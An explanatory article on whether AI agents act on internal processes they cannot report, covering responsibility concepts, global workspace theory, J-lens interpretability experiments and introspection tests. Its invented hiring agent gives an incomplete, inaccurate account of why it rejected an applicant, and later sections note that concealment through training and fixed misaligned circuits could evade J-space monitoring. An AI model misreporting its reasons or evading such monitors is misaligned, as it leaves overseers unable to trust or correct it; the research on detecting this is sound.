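# Responsibility for background processes that an artificial agent cannot report

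## What does it mean for an agent to act on processes it cannot report?

An artificial agent is a computer system that works on a task over many steps with little supervision. It reads material, makes choices, acts on them through other software and, in most current designs, answers questions about what it did. Most agents run on a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to produce text. An agent's statements about its conduct come from one part of the system, and much of what determines that conduct may happen in other parts.

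An agent's inability to report a process matters because people ordinarily assign responsibility by asking whether someone controlled an act and understood what they were doing, and they often judge understanding by asking for an explanation. Humans also act on processes they cannot describe. Psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers have studied those processes for decades, so much of the vocabulary used for artificial agents comes from that research.

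An agent's *reporting layer* is the part that produces its statements about what it is doing and why. A *background process* is one that changes what the agent does but whose content is unavailable to the reporting layer. This definition excludes a cooling fan, which doesn't affect the agent's choices, and any calculation that the agent can describe accurately on request.

### An invented hiring case

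In this invented example, an employer (the *deployer*) leases an agent from the company that built it (the *developer*) and uses it to screen job applications. For each application, the agent reads the CV, consults a file of memory notes about the employer's earlier decisions, marks the application "interview" or "reject", and writes a few sentences of explanation.

A separate program also affects the result. Every night it rewrites the memory notes to keep them short, and sometimes it changes their meaning. One note originally recorded that two recruits from small firms had needed extra training. After several rewrites, it has become a claim that small firms prepare people badly. The agent's own training affects the result too, because it left the agent favouring graduates of certain schools. Nobody wrote a rule to favour them, and nobody at either company knows about this preference.

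The agent rejects an applicant who attended none of the favoured schools and spent six years at a small firm. It explains the rejection by citing the applicant's limited experience of managing budgets. The applicant's experience is limited, but that did not decide the outcome. The agent would have marked the same application "interview" if it had worked from the original notes and had no preference among schools. In its explanation, the agent mentions neither the rewriting of the notes nor the schools. These facts are stipulated here, but establishing them would be most of the work in a real case.

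### How information becomes available for report

Global workspace theory is a prominent account of why people can report only some of what goes on in their heads. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in the 1980s, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues turned it into a theory of the brain.

Global workspace theory starts from many specialised processes running in parallel, such as those that recognise faces, parse sentences and keep the body upright. Each is fast, narrow and largely cut off from the others. Their outputs compete to enter the workspace, which has very little room. In the version that Dehaene (2026) teaches at the Collège de France, only one coalition of processes gets in at a time. The winning content is then broadcast to all the other processes, and any of them can use it. Baars (1997), in *Global Workspace Theory*, compares consciousness to a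 bright spot in a theatre. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, explain that the broadcast reaches the processes that produce speech, so a person can then usually report what has entered the workspace.

In *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* (2001), Dehaene and Naccache argued that a considerable amount of processing needs no consciousness. They said that the tasks that do need it include keeping information in mind over time, combining operations in new ways and starting intentional behaviour spontaneously. A process outside the workspace can therefore be powerful at its own specialised task, but its results are not widely available to other processes.

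The theory's claims about the brain have had a mixed record. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025), Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues measured brain activity in 256 people looking at faces, objects and letters, to test predictions that supporters of both theories had agreed on in advance. Frontal cortex carried information about the category of what a person saw, as workspace theorists expected. But it carried little about which way the face, object or letter was facing, and the burst of frontal activity that the theory predicts when an image disappears was generally missing. These failures concern where and when broadcasting happens in the brain. Ferrante and colleagues point out that theorists could revise those claims and keep the theory's computational core. The core is the part that could apply to a machine.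 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has since described a workspace-like structure in a language model, in *A global workspace in language models* (2026).

### Access and experience

In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995), the philosopher Ned Block distinguishes two senses of "conscious" that are easy to confuse. A state is *access-conscious* if its content is poised for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. It is *phenomenally conscious* if there is something it feels like to be in it, as there is with a toothache. Of the three criteria for access consciousness, Block gives the least weight to speech, and so to report, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states. But he adds that report is often the best practical guide to access consciousness.

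Blindsight is an example of acting on information without having access to it. Damage to the primary visual cortex can leave a person blind in part of the visual field. Some of these patients insist that they see nothing there, but when made to choose between two answers about something shown in that area, they choose correctly far more often than chance would predict. The best-studied patient, GY, lost the right half of his visual field after a traffic accident at age eight. Yet Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, cites tests in which GY judged the direction of a moving stimulus almost perfectly.

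The information affects the answer, but the patient cannot do much else with it. *The nature of blindsight* (Derrien, Garric and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which GY had to give the opposite of the correct answer, such as "right" for an arrow pointing left. He could do the ordinary version of the task but fell to chance on the reversed one. Reversing an answer takes very little reasoning, but the answer has to be available to reason with.

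Some researchers had concluded from blindsight patients that the function of experience is to make information usable. Block thought this inference was mistaken. The patients lack access to the information as well as experience of it, so the missing access alone may explain why they fail to use it. To separate the two, he imagined a "superblindsight" patient who learns to prompt himself and then simply knows what is in his blind field. This patient would have access to the visual information without any visual experience of it. No such patient seems to exist, but Block needed only for one to be possible.

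The distinction between access and phenomenal consciousness remains in dispute. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025) argue in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness* that a state must have both access and phenomenal character to be conscious, and that an AI system could have access to its internal states without being conscious. Phillips replies in *In defense of a distinction* that this builds a contested theory into the definitions, since Block claimed that experience can occur without access. Both sides accept that the two concepts differ, which is all that the definition of a background process requires, because it depends only on access. Calling the preference for certain schools a background process therefore leaves open whether the agent feels anything.

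### Three kinds of background process

An artificial agent's reporting layer can miss influences on its behavior in at least three ways, and the differences affect who could find those influences and who could change them.

One kind of process an agent may be unable to report is *computation inside the network*. A neural network turns its input into output through many layers of arithmetic, and only some of the intermediate results are in a form that can affect what the model would say about itself. The layout of a CV might shift the result towards "reject" without the agent being able to report that influence. The same network often both screens the CV and writes the explanation, so the reporting layer is a role that parts of the system play some of the time, and it need not be a separate component.

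*Modules around the model* are separate programs, and the model receives only their results. A memory writer condenses records into notes for later use, a router sends each request to one of several models, and a filter removes or blocks text on its way in or out. In the hiring case, the agent can read the note about small firms and could quote it word for word, but it cannot tell from the note that a program rewrote it or what the earlier wording was. An honest report from the agent would therefore pass the distortion on as the employer's own experience.

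An agent may also be unable to report *dispositions laid down in training*. Training adjusts a network's numerical weights until its outputs come closer to what the developer wants, and it can leave tendencies that nobody intended. Unlike a computation, which is an event, a disposition is a standing fact about the agent. A disposition to favour certain schools shows itself in particular computations whenever the agent reads a school's name, but access to one of those computations would not give the agent access to the disposition. The agent might correctly report that a school had counted in an applicant's favour on Tuesday and still have no information that it favours the same schools every week. The finished network also does not come with a record of which training examples produced the habit.

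### What an agent cannot report and what it merely does not

Silence about an influence is weak evidence that the agent has no access to it. Dehaene and Naccache use "verbalizable" for content that a model is ready to report if asked, whether or not it ever does. In the hiring case, the explanation might omit the schools because no computation about them can reach the reporting layer. It might also omit them because the form asks for a single reason, or because training has taught the agent that mentioning schools earns poor ratings. In the last two situations the influence is not a background process, and the last looks more like concealment than ignorance.

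The same doubt applies to blindsight. Most researchers hold that the patients' visual information is outside awareness. Phillips argues that their vision is conscious but faint and abnormal, and that they decline to call it seeing. A person who says yes only when a signal passes a high threshold will keep saying no to weak signals. If the same person has to choose which of two intervals contained the stimulus, the threshold no longer matters, because they only need to compare the two. One weak experience could therefore produce both good guesses and sincere denials. Some patients do better when asked whether they were "aware" of something than when asked whether they "saw" it, which counts in his favour.

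Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, answer with a 2011 experiment on GY by Persaud and colleagues. The experimenters weakened the images in his good field until he did equally well on both sides. He still reported awareness on 43% of trials in the good field and 3% in the blind one. He was just as willing to bet money on his blind-field answers, which makes general caution an unlikely explanation for the difference in his reports. But those bets tracked his accuracy less well from trial to trial, so he knew he was good at the task but was worse at telling which answers were right. The experiment makes simple reticence hard to believe, but Phillips can still say that GY applies a different threshold on each side because the experiences differ in kind.

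The methods apply to artificial agents better than the conclusion does. An investigator can reword the question, change the agent's incentive to answer candidly, or set a task that the agent can do only if it can reason with the information. Access also varies with circumstances, and Block notes that a thought that is accessible now may not be accessible later. "Cannot report" therefore always means "cannot report under some range of questions and conditions", and a claim about a particular agent should state that range.

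### Senses of "responsible"

"Who is responsible for the rejection?" can mean at least five different things.

| Sense | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Something made the outcome happen | A loose roof tile falls and dents a car |
| Attributability | The act expresses the agent's own attitudes or character | A man sneers at a colleague's accent out of real contempt |
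| Answerability | Others can fairly ask the agent for its reasons | A teacher who fails an essay owes the pupil an explanation of the mark |
| Accountability | The agent is liable to blame, sanction or a duty to repair | A driver who hits a cyclist while texting deserves blame and must make amends |
| Legal liability | The law imposes a penalty or a duty to pay | An employer pays for damage an employee did on a delivery round, though the employer was not at fault |

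These can occur separately in ordinary life, as the tile and the delivery round show, and also in the hiring case. The nightly program is a cause of the rejection, as the tile is a cause of the dent, but nobody would hold the program accountable. It is harder to decide what is attributable to the agent. The agent can report neither its preference for certain schools nor the altered note, but the preference is part of its settled way of judging, while the note's alteration came from outside. Someone might therefore count only the preference as the agent's own.

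A process that an agent cannot report can still cause its actions. The lack of access most directly affects answerability, because an agent that cannot identify what caused its decision cannot explain it accurately when the applicant asks why. Philosophers disagree about whether lack of access also removes blame. The employer's legal liability is a separate question and may not depend on what the agent could report.

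## Do present AI systems have processes outside what they can report?

It is easy to see why a model cannot report what the separate programs around it do. It is harder to establish whether a neural network also has processes of its own that it cannot report. An investigator has to find out what the network could say about itself if asked, and then show that something it could not report affects what it does.

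*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments behind Anthropic's announcement of a workspace-like structure. The researchers worked mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key results on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. Anthropic invited three outside commentaries and published them together as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Dehaene and Naccache wrote one. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who write for the nonprofit Eleos AI Research on possible consciousness in AI systems, wrote another. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote the third and tried to reproduce the findings on an open model.

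### From an activation to a list of words

A language model handles text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, and every layer of the network reads the list and adds to its numbers. The list's values at one layer and position are called an *activation*. In the first layer, the activation encodes little more than the token itself. In the last layer, multiplying it by a fixed matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine what the model writes next. Most of the computation happens in the layers in between, whose activations have no ready-made interpretation.

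The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, provides an approximate one. A tiny change to the activation at some layer and position passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer activation, both at the same position and at later ones. Because the change is tiny, the shift is proportional to it, so a matrix of rates, called the *Jacobian matrix*, can describe the relationship. Each entry gives how fast one number in the final activation changes as one number in the earlier activation changes.

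A Jacobian from a single text mixes the model's general readiness to mention a concept with whatever it is doing with the concept in that text. Gurnee and colleagues wanted only the general readiness, so they averaged over many positions and a thousand texts of 128 tokens each:

$$J_\ell = \underset{p,\; m,\; n \ge m}{\text{mean}} \; \frac{\partial z_n}{\partial h_{\ell,m}}$$

Here $h_{\ell,m}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $m$, and $z_n$ is the final-layer activation at the same or a later position $n$. The fraction is the Jacobian, and "mean" stands for the average over both positions and over the texts $p$. The result is one matrix $J_\ell$ for each layer. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by that matrix and then apply the model's own last steps:

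$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The function "norm" rescales the numbers as the model does before producing output. $W_U$ is the fixed matrix that turns a final activation into token scores, and "softmax" converts those scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The highest-ranked tokens are words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, on average across contexts.

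*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, includes a small example from an open Gemma model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". An older method, the logit lens, which applies the final matrix directly to earlier layers, showed "spider" only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24. The word is not in the prompt and would make a poor next word.

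The averaging is meant to pick out what a model could say rather than what it is about to say. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that they might have planted a thought in it. While it read the question, they added the J-lens direction for "lightning" to its activations. The model reported lightning, but only when its answer reached the point of naming the thought. Across 100 concepts, it named the planted one in more than half of the trials.

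The lens is still imprecise, so a concept's absence from the readout is weaker evidence than its presence. It can label only concepts that have a single token, so "blackmail" shows up as "black", and its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the network. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), a mathematical analysis of the method, reports that the large values in the Jacobians cluster on a small share of position pairs. It treats the other pairs as noise and proposes dropping them from the average.

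### The J-space

The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction among the activations, called a *J-lens vector*. There are more tokens than there are numbers in an activation, so a large enough mixture of these vectors could typically reproduce any activation at all. Gurnee and colleagues found, however, that only a few are strongly active at once. They define the *J-space* as the set of activations that a small mixture can build. Any activation $h$ then splits into two parts:

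$$h = \sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i + r, \qquad a_i \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k$$

$v_i$ is the J-lens vector for token $i$, $a_i$ is the amount of that vector, and $S$ is a set of at most $k$ tokens, with $k$ usually no more than 25. The researchers choose the tokens and amounts to make the remainder $r$ as small as they can. The sum of the terms $a_i v_i$ is the activation's J-space component, and $r$ is the part of the activation outside the J-space.

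Most of the activity is in $r$. In the layers the researchers measured, the J-space component explained at most about 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions would explain. *J-Space* cautions that this figure is not a share of the model's information. A large remainder also doesn't prove that background processes exist, because it might do nothing, or the model might be able to report it in some other way.

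To check for another route, the researchers needed a way to exchange one concept for another inside the network. Their *swap* reads how much of two J-lens vectors an activation contains and trades the amounts:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big), \qquad c = V^{\dagger}h$$

$V$ holds the two vectors, $V^{\dagger}$ is the matrix that recovers the amounts $c$ from the activation, and $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. The rest of the activation is unchanged. Sonnet 4.5 silently picked soccer when asked to think of a sport, and swapping soccer for rugby made it answer "Rugby".

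The researchers then recorded the model's activations for many concepts without using the lens, and split each into its J-space component and the remainder. The J-space component held 6–7% of the variance. Swapping one concept's J-space component for another's put the new concept among the model's top five answers on 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same strength, did so on 5%, and this smaller effect disappeared when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space. Information outside the J-space seems to reach the model's reports only by entering it first. The J-space is therefore a fair approximation of what the reporting layer can draw on, at least for concepts with one-word names.

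### Writing Spanish and breaking lines

If the J-space is roughly what a model can report, a background process should keep working when someone changes the J-space or when the relevant information never enters it. Gurnee and colleagues tested both conditions.

The language test used eight short passages whose language was obvious but never named. The model performed four kinds of task on each passage, with and without the language swapped for another in the J-space. The line-length test used eleven passages with lines of regular width. A model continuing such a passage must track how many characters a line holds to break the next line in the right place. In this test, the swap replaced every count in the forties with the corresponding count in the sixties.

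| Task | Answer without the swap | Answer with the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Yes | Yes |
| Say how long the line is | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the line's length | F | S |
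| Continue with correct line breaks | Break at about the right column | Same break |

Across the eight passages, Sonnet 4.5's answers about the language changed to match the swapped-in language on essentially every trial, while its continuations and its detection of a foreign sentence hardly changed. In the swapped condition, the model will call the passage French if asked, but will still continue it in Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens readouts about equally often in all four kinds of task. The model therefore had the language available for report throughout, but the processes that continued the text did not depend on that representation.

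In the line-length experiment, no numbers appeared in the readouts while the model was simply continuing the text, yet it broke the line at about the right place. When the researchers asked for the length, numbers appeared at twenty positions in the example passage. Numbers appeared at even more positions when they asked for the first letter, though the model never had to write a number. The count can therefore guide the line break from outside the J-space, and a question can bring it into that space.

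Sonnet 4.5 can state the length of the line when asked, which is evidence against calling the count a background process. But the researchers did not ask it why it had broken the line there, and a model could know that a line has 46 characters without being able to report that this number determined the break. Dehaene and Naccache mention earlier work by the same group in which a model's description of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had added them. The line-length test shows that behaviour can rely on information outside the J-space, but it does not show how much of the process the model could describe afterwards.

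### Silent reasoning mostly passes through the J-space

Multi-step reasoning gives a different result. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and "spider" appears in its middle layers although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in those layers changed the answer to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, swaps of this kind produced the matching answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on Haiku 4.5.

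The model might also have been reasoning with another version of the concept. To test this, the researchers averaged its activations over prompts that hint at the same unspoken concept in different ways, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. This gave them a representation that did not depend on the lens, which they split as before. Over 90 questions, swapping the J-space part flipped 61% of answers, although that part typically explained only 10–15% of the variance. Swapping the rest flipped 28%, but only 6% when they held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values. Most of this effect had therefore come from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

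Nanda considers a simpler explanation. The network may have a general direction for Frenchness and add "capital city" to it to get Paris, without using France as a separate step. Swapping France would then change the answer only because it also swaps Paris. Gurnee and colleagues have some evidence against this. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth, so the model seems to use the intermediate before it has worked out the answer. Nanda finds this persuasive for Claude. In the open model he tested, Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate, which fits the simpler explanation. He suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy to need two steps.

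The lens also misses cases. Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country, month, animal or number word for another in prompts that ask different things about it, such as a country's capital or its main language. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in the J-space's true counterpart along directions that the lens gets wrong. This ambiguity matters less for the line-length test, because there the lens detected the numbers once a question called for them.

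### What a model can do with the J-space suppressed

Each swap changed one concept. Gurnee and colleagues also removed J-space content wholesale, a procedure called *ablation*. At every position, over a band of layers, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and deleted the activation's component along each. They left out vectors for tokens the model was already likely to output next, since deleting those would have blocked the model's output as well as its reasoning. They made the ablation stronger by widening the band.

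Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on the two-step questions almost to zero. It impaired ordinary text prediction much less, and the damage varied across fourteen tasks. Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, judging whether a review was positive or negative, finding the odd one out, judging grammar and copying an answer out of a passage. It fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 on translation, summaries, analogies, trivia and writing sonnets. Performance on school mathematics declined much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues think this is because a model that writes the steps down doesn't have to hold them in the J-space.

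A narrower ablation showed more directly that a model can lose most of its ability to report a planted thought while its ordinary output stays almost the same. The researchers switched off the 1% of *attention heads* (the components that carry information from one position in the text to later ones) that best relay J-space content. The model then reported a planted thought 9% of the time, down from 54%. Its most likely next word changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when the researchers switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads.

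The J-space also seems to help a model avoid saying something. Dehaene and Naccache had suggested a test from research on human consciousness, in which a person must avoid an obvious response. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage that implied France without naming it, and asked it either to name the country or to name a different one. Ablating "France" in the early J-space layers left Claude almost as able to name the country, but when asked for a different one, it failed to avoid "France" about five times as often. This is a single task, but it suggests that a concept may need to be in the J-space before the model can deliberately avoid it, even though the concept can affect the output without being there.

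A task that survives ablation of the J-space may still normally run inside it, since the network may have more than one way to do the task. *J-Space* also notes that stronger ablations, or ablations in later layers, can make the output incoherent, so some failures after ablation may come from general damage to the network.

### Is the J-space a workspace?

Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space a global workspace because its contents are available for report, reasoning and many later operations, as global workspace theory requires of conscious contents in people. Much of the dispute about the paper concerns this label. The label matters for background processes because a true workspace would give a network a single boundary between what it can report and what it can't.

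Dehaene and Naccache, whose theory inspired the work, regard the finding as a landmark. Their main reservation is about *ignition*, the all-or-none response in which a stimulus near the threshold of awareness either triggers a sudden, widespread burst of brain activity or dies away. They did not think the early drafts showed this pattern. Gurnee and colleagues then fed the model blends of two country names, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activation varied in proportion to the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it settled close to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as a step towards ignition but still list ignition as not fully demonstrated.

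Dehaene and Naccache's other large reservation is that language models mostly lack *recurrence*. A brain sustains conscious content through loops, in which later areas feed back to earlier ones, while a language model passes information through its layers in one direction, once for each token. They allow that a long stack of layers might serve some of the same function, and that a model which takes its own output as input has a kind of loop. They also doubted that a workspace could hold 25 concepts when human working memory holds three or four. Later tests with word lists found only about six unrelated words present at a time across all the layers, and one or two in any single layer.

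Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long distinguish three claims that someone might make by saying that a model has a "workspace". The weakest is that the model has a *privileged set* of representations that it can report and reason with. A stronger claim is that this set is a *privileged stream*, held together by shared mechanisms so that current contents affect what enters next. The strongest is that the model has a full *workspace*, which also connects specialised modules and broadcasts the same contents to all of them. Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for the set and suggestive evidence for the stream, but they think important pieces of the full workspace are missing. Gurnee and colleagues themselves say that they have not found clearly separate modules.

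They also point out that the J-lens selects directions with large effects on later output, so some of the J-space's wide influence could come from how the researchers picked it out. *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, a newsletter article, reports a harsher version of this objection from the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who says the paper drops most requirements for a workspace except "things that naturally go along with reportability". The objection is stronger against the label "workspace" than against the experiments, because the lens's definition does not guarantee that swapping a reportable concept will redirect silent reasoning without changing the continuation of a text. Butlin and his co-authors say that nobody could have taken that pattern for granted.

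If a model has a privileged set of representations it can report, and others also affect its behaviour, then the agent acts partly on things it cannot report. This is true whether or not the reportable representations form a stream. Stronger claims, such as that they do form a stream, matter for predicting what a model can report. If they are only a loose set, each kind of task might have its own boundary between what the model can and cannot report. A test showing that a model can report its reasoning about geography would then be little evidence that it can report its reasoning about job applicants.

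### Results on other models

Nanda, with two junior researchers, built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 texts, and he says they replicated the core claims, but some results were weaker. Swaps changed the model's reports weakly but in the expected direction, and telling the model to hold something in mind had a moderate effect on the readouts. The layers divided into bands less cleanly than in Claude. Tests with foreign-language words and misspellings worked, while those with planned rhymes and mental arithmetic failed. Nanda attributes the failures to possible mistakes of his own or to a less capable model. A forum post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports failure on a far smaller model from 2019.

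Nanda does not list the language swap, the line-break test or the wholesale ablation as replicated, though their results bear most directly on background processes. All three results come from the developer of the models, and the two clearest are based on eight and eleven passages. The effects were large and consistent, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but it is unknown whether other companies' models divide their processing in the same way.

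Nanda describes the J-lens as a way to find the values a model stores, which normally tells little about how the model computes them. In Qwen, however, his team found that Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared when a sentence was ambiguous, such as "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." When the team pushed the activations away from those tokens, the model missed the pun more often and praised eggs as a breakfast. These preliminary results suggest that a model may sometimes represent the procedure it is running, as well as its results, in a form it could put into words.

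### Well-practised behaviour

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a computation needs the J-space when the network must pass a result to whichever process the situation requires, and bypasses it when the computation has become automatic. Nanda gives a reason to expect this. If many circuits (groups of components that perform one computation together) produce and use a concept, they all gain from a shared format, but a circuit that receives the concept from only one source can use a private format. Training that rewards the same response to the same cue thousands of times seems a likely way to produce a private format.

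Gurnee and colleagues therefore warn that reading the J-space may not catch all misconduct. A misaligned behaviour that training has reinforced often enough might become a fixed circuit and never appear there. Signs of the hidden aim did appear in the readouts of two models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. But Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot predict whether an arbitrary computation will use the J-space.

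Nobody has run these tests on an agent that screens job applications. The task has features of both kinds of computation. Weighing an applicant's history against an unusual vacancy takes flexible reasoning, which the two-step results suggest would leave traces in the J-space. Sorting a CV into "interview" or "reject" is more like judging whether a review is positive, which Sonnet 4.5 did almost as well with its J-space suppressed. A preference for certain schools could affect the decision through either kind of computation. If a connection outside the J-space linked a school's name to the verdict, the agent could still name the applicant's school when asked, just as Sonnet 4.5 could state the length of a line, without having access to the name's effect on its decision.

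## How far can an agent's own account of itself be trusted?

People can usually give a reason for what they did, but they can be sincere and still be wrong about the cause. Psychologists call this *confabulation*. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and almost all denied that it could have mattered.

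In a later experiment, reported in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time, they explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

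A language model has learned from many human explanations, so it can give a plausible reason for almost any decision, whether or not it has access to the cause. A *self-report* is anything an agent says about its own states, reasons or dispositions. It is *grounded* if the state it describes caused it. A self-report can be accurate without being grounded. The hiring agent might say that it values budget experience because it does, or because employers in its training text usually say they do. To test for grounding, researchers have put a known state into a model and checked whether the model can report it.

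### Planting a concept and asking about it

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, devised the best-known test of this kind in 2025. A researcher records a model's activations on text about a concept, such as bread, and subtracts its activations on neutral text. The difference is a *concept vector*, and adding it to the model's activations pushes the model towards the concept. The researcher then tells the model that "thoughts" can be injected into its network and will be on some trials, and asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. The prompt is the same with and without an injection, so the model cannot find the answer in the text. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), models could at least sometimes detect and describe what Lindsey had injected.

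Detecting an injected concept and naming it are different abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. When the concept was injected at the most favourable layer, Qwen claimed to detect something in 54% of its coherent answers and Llama in 32%. Neither claimed to detect anything in the few dozen trials without an injection. But even at their best layers, Qwen named the right concept only 14% of the time and Llama 13%. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time.

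Lederman and Mahowald found that when the models guessed the injected word wrongly, they fell back on common, concrete, pleasant words. If the models were detecting an injection by reading its content, their wrong guesses should have been related to that content. Writing the injected word into the model's side of the conversation before asking the question raised correct naming by up to 18 percentage points and detection by up to 11. When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, correct naming dropped sharply. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models register that something odd has happened and then guess what it was, helped by the injected vector, which is still pushing them towards the right word. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view of people.

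Some of the "yes" answers are also unreliable. In one of the settings where detection worked best, Qwen answered "yes" 29% of the time when asked whether it had gained the feeling of having hands. Lederman and Mahowald still regard the detection as real because Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than it made such absurd claims.

In the planted-thought test in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could often name concepts that Gurnee and colleagues had planted only while it was reading the question. This makes it harder to claim that models never read the content of their internal states. However, the test used J-lens vectors, which are by construction good at making the model produce a particular word. It also seems to have started the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought, so it was a better measure of whether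 the model could name a planted thought than of whether it could notice one.

Even when a model detects an injected thought, it may only be registering that its state is unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that in Lindsey's design, the model's state was unusual on every trial with an injection and on no others, so a model that only registered unusual states would score just as well. They added a condition in which the activations were left alone but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed the ordinary test, often classed this as an injected thought too. When the models were given a manipulated prompt as a third possible answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

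Singh and colleagues want evidence of a second-order process, in which one state of the model represents something about another. They note that a simple rule could reliably print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large, without monitoring anything as such. That is a fair objection to calling the result self-awareness. But a report only needs the right cause to be grounded, so the rule's output would count as grounded. It would also explain almost nothing, because it would not show what had changed or what effect the change had.

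Singh and colleagues found a more basic problem with another kind of test, in which models learn to predict labels that researchers derived from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words predicted the labels about as well as the models did. An agent's explanations can be checked in the same way. If an outsider could have written the hiring agent's explanation from the CV alone, the explanation's plausibility is not evidence that the agent had access to its own reasons.

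### From detection to an answer

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, looked for the components that turn an injected change into a report. They showed a model ten labelled words and injected a concept vector at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not use its own writing as a clue. Three open models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters (adjustable weights), picked the right word in 44% to 66% of injected trials on average, compared with 10% expected by chance. These figures somewhat overstate the models' ability, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in a preliminary round.

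The researchers traced the model's answers to two small groups of attention heads. *Gate heads* in the middle layers affect whether the model reports any change, and one or two *router heads* in a later layer help select the word it names. In one test, the researchers copied the gate heads' outputs from a run with one word injected and the router heads' outputs from a run with another. The model named the word from the router heads' run about 38% to 40% of the time and the word from the gate heads' run 3% to 5% of the time. When they reset the gate heads to their values from a run with no injection, the model tended to answer "none", even though the router heads still carried the location.

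A model can therefore hold information that would support a correct report and still answer that nothing happened. Lederman and Mahowald found a related pattern on trials where their models denied an injection that had taken place. The middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than on trials without an injection, but the late layers suppressed this preference.

Zou and colleagues count detecting an anomaly as a form of introspective access, rather than an alternative to it, if the internal change causes the report and the model is not just translating the change directly into an answer. Whether or not it counts as introspection, the ability would not help much with the hiring agent's preference for certain schools. A mechanism that responds to departures from how the network normally runs, such as an injected vector, would miss the preference because it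 is part of how the network normally runs.

### A state that changes choices and goes unreported

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) studies an injected state that has large effects on what a model does. Valen Tagliabue, Leonard Dung and Cameron Berg had earlier identified a "pain direction" in several open models by comparing activations on sentences about pain with those on matched sentences about fear, sadness and other states. The name refers to the sentences about pain and leaves open whether the model feels anything.

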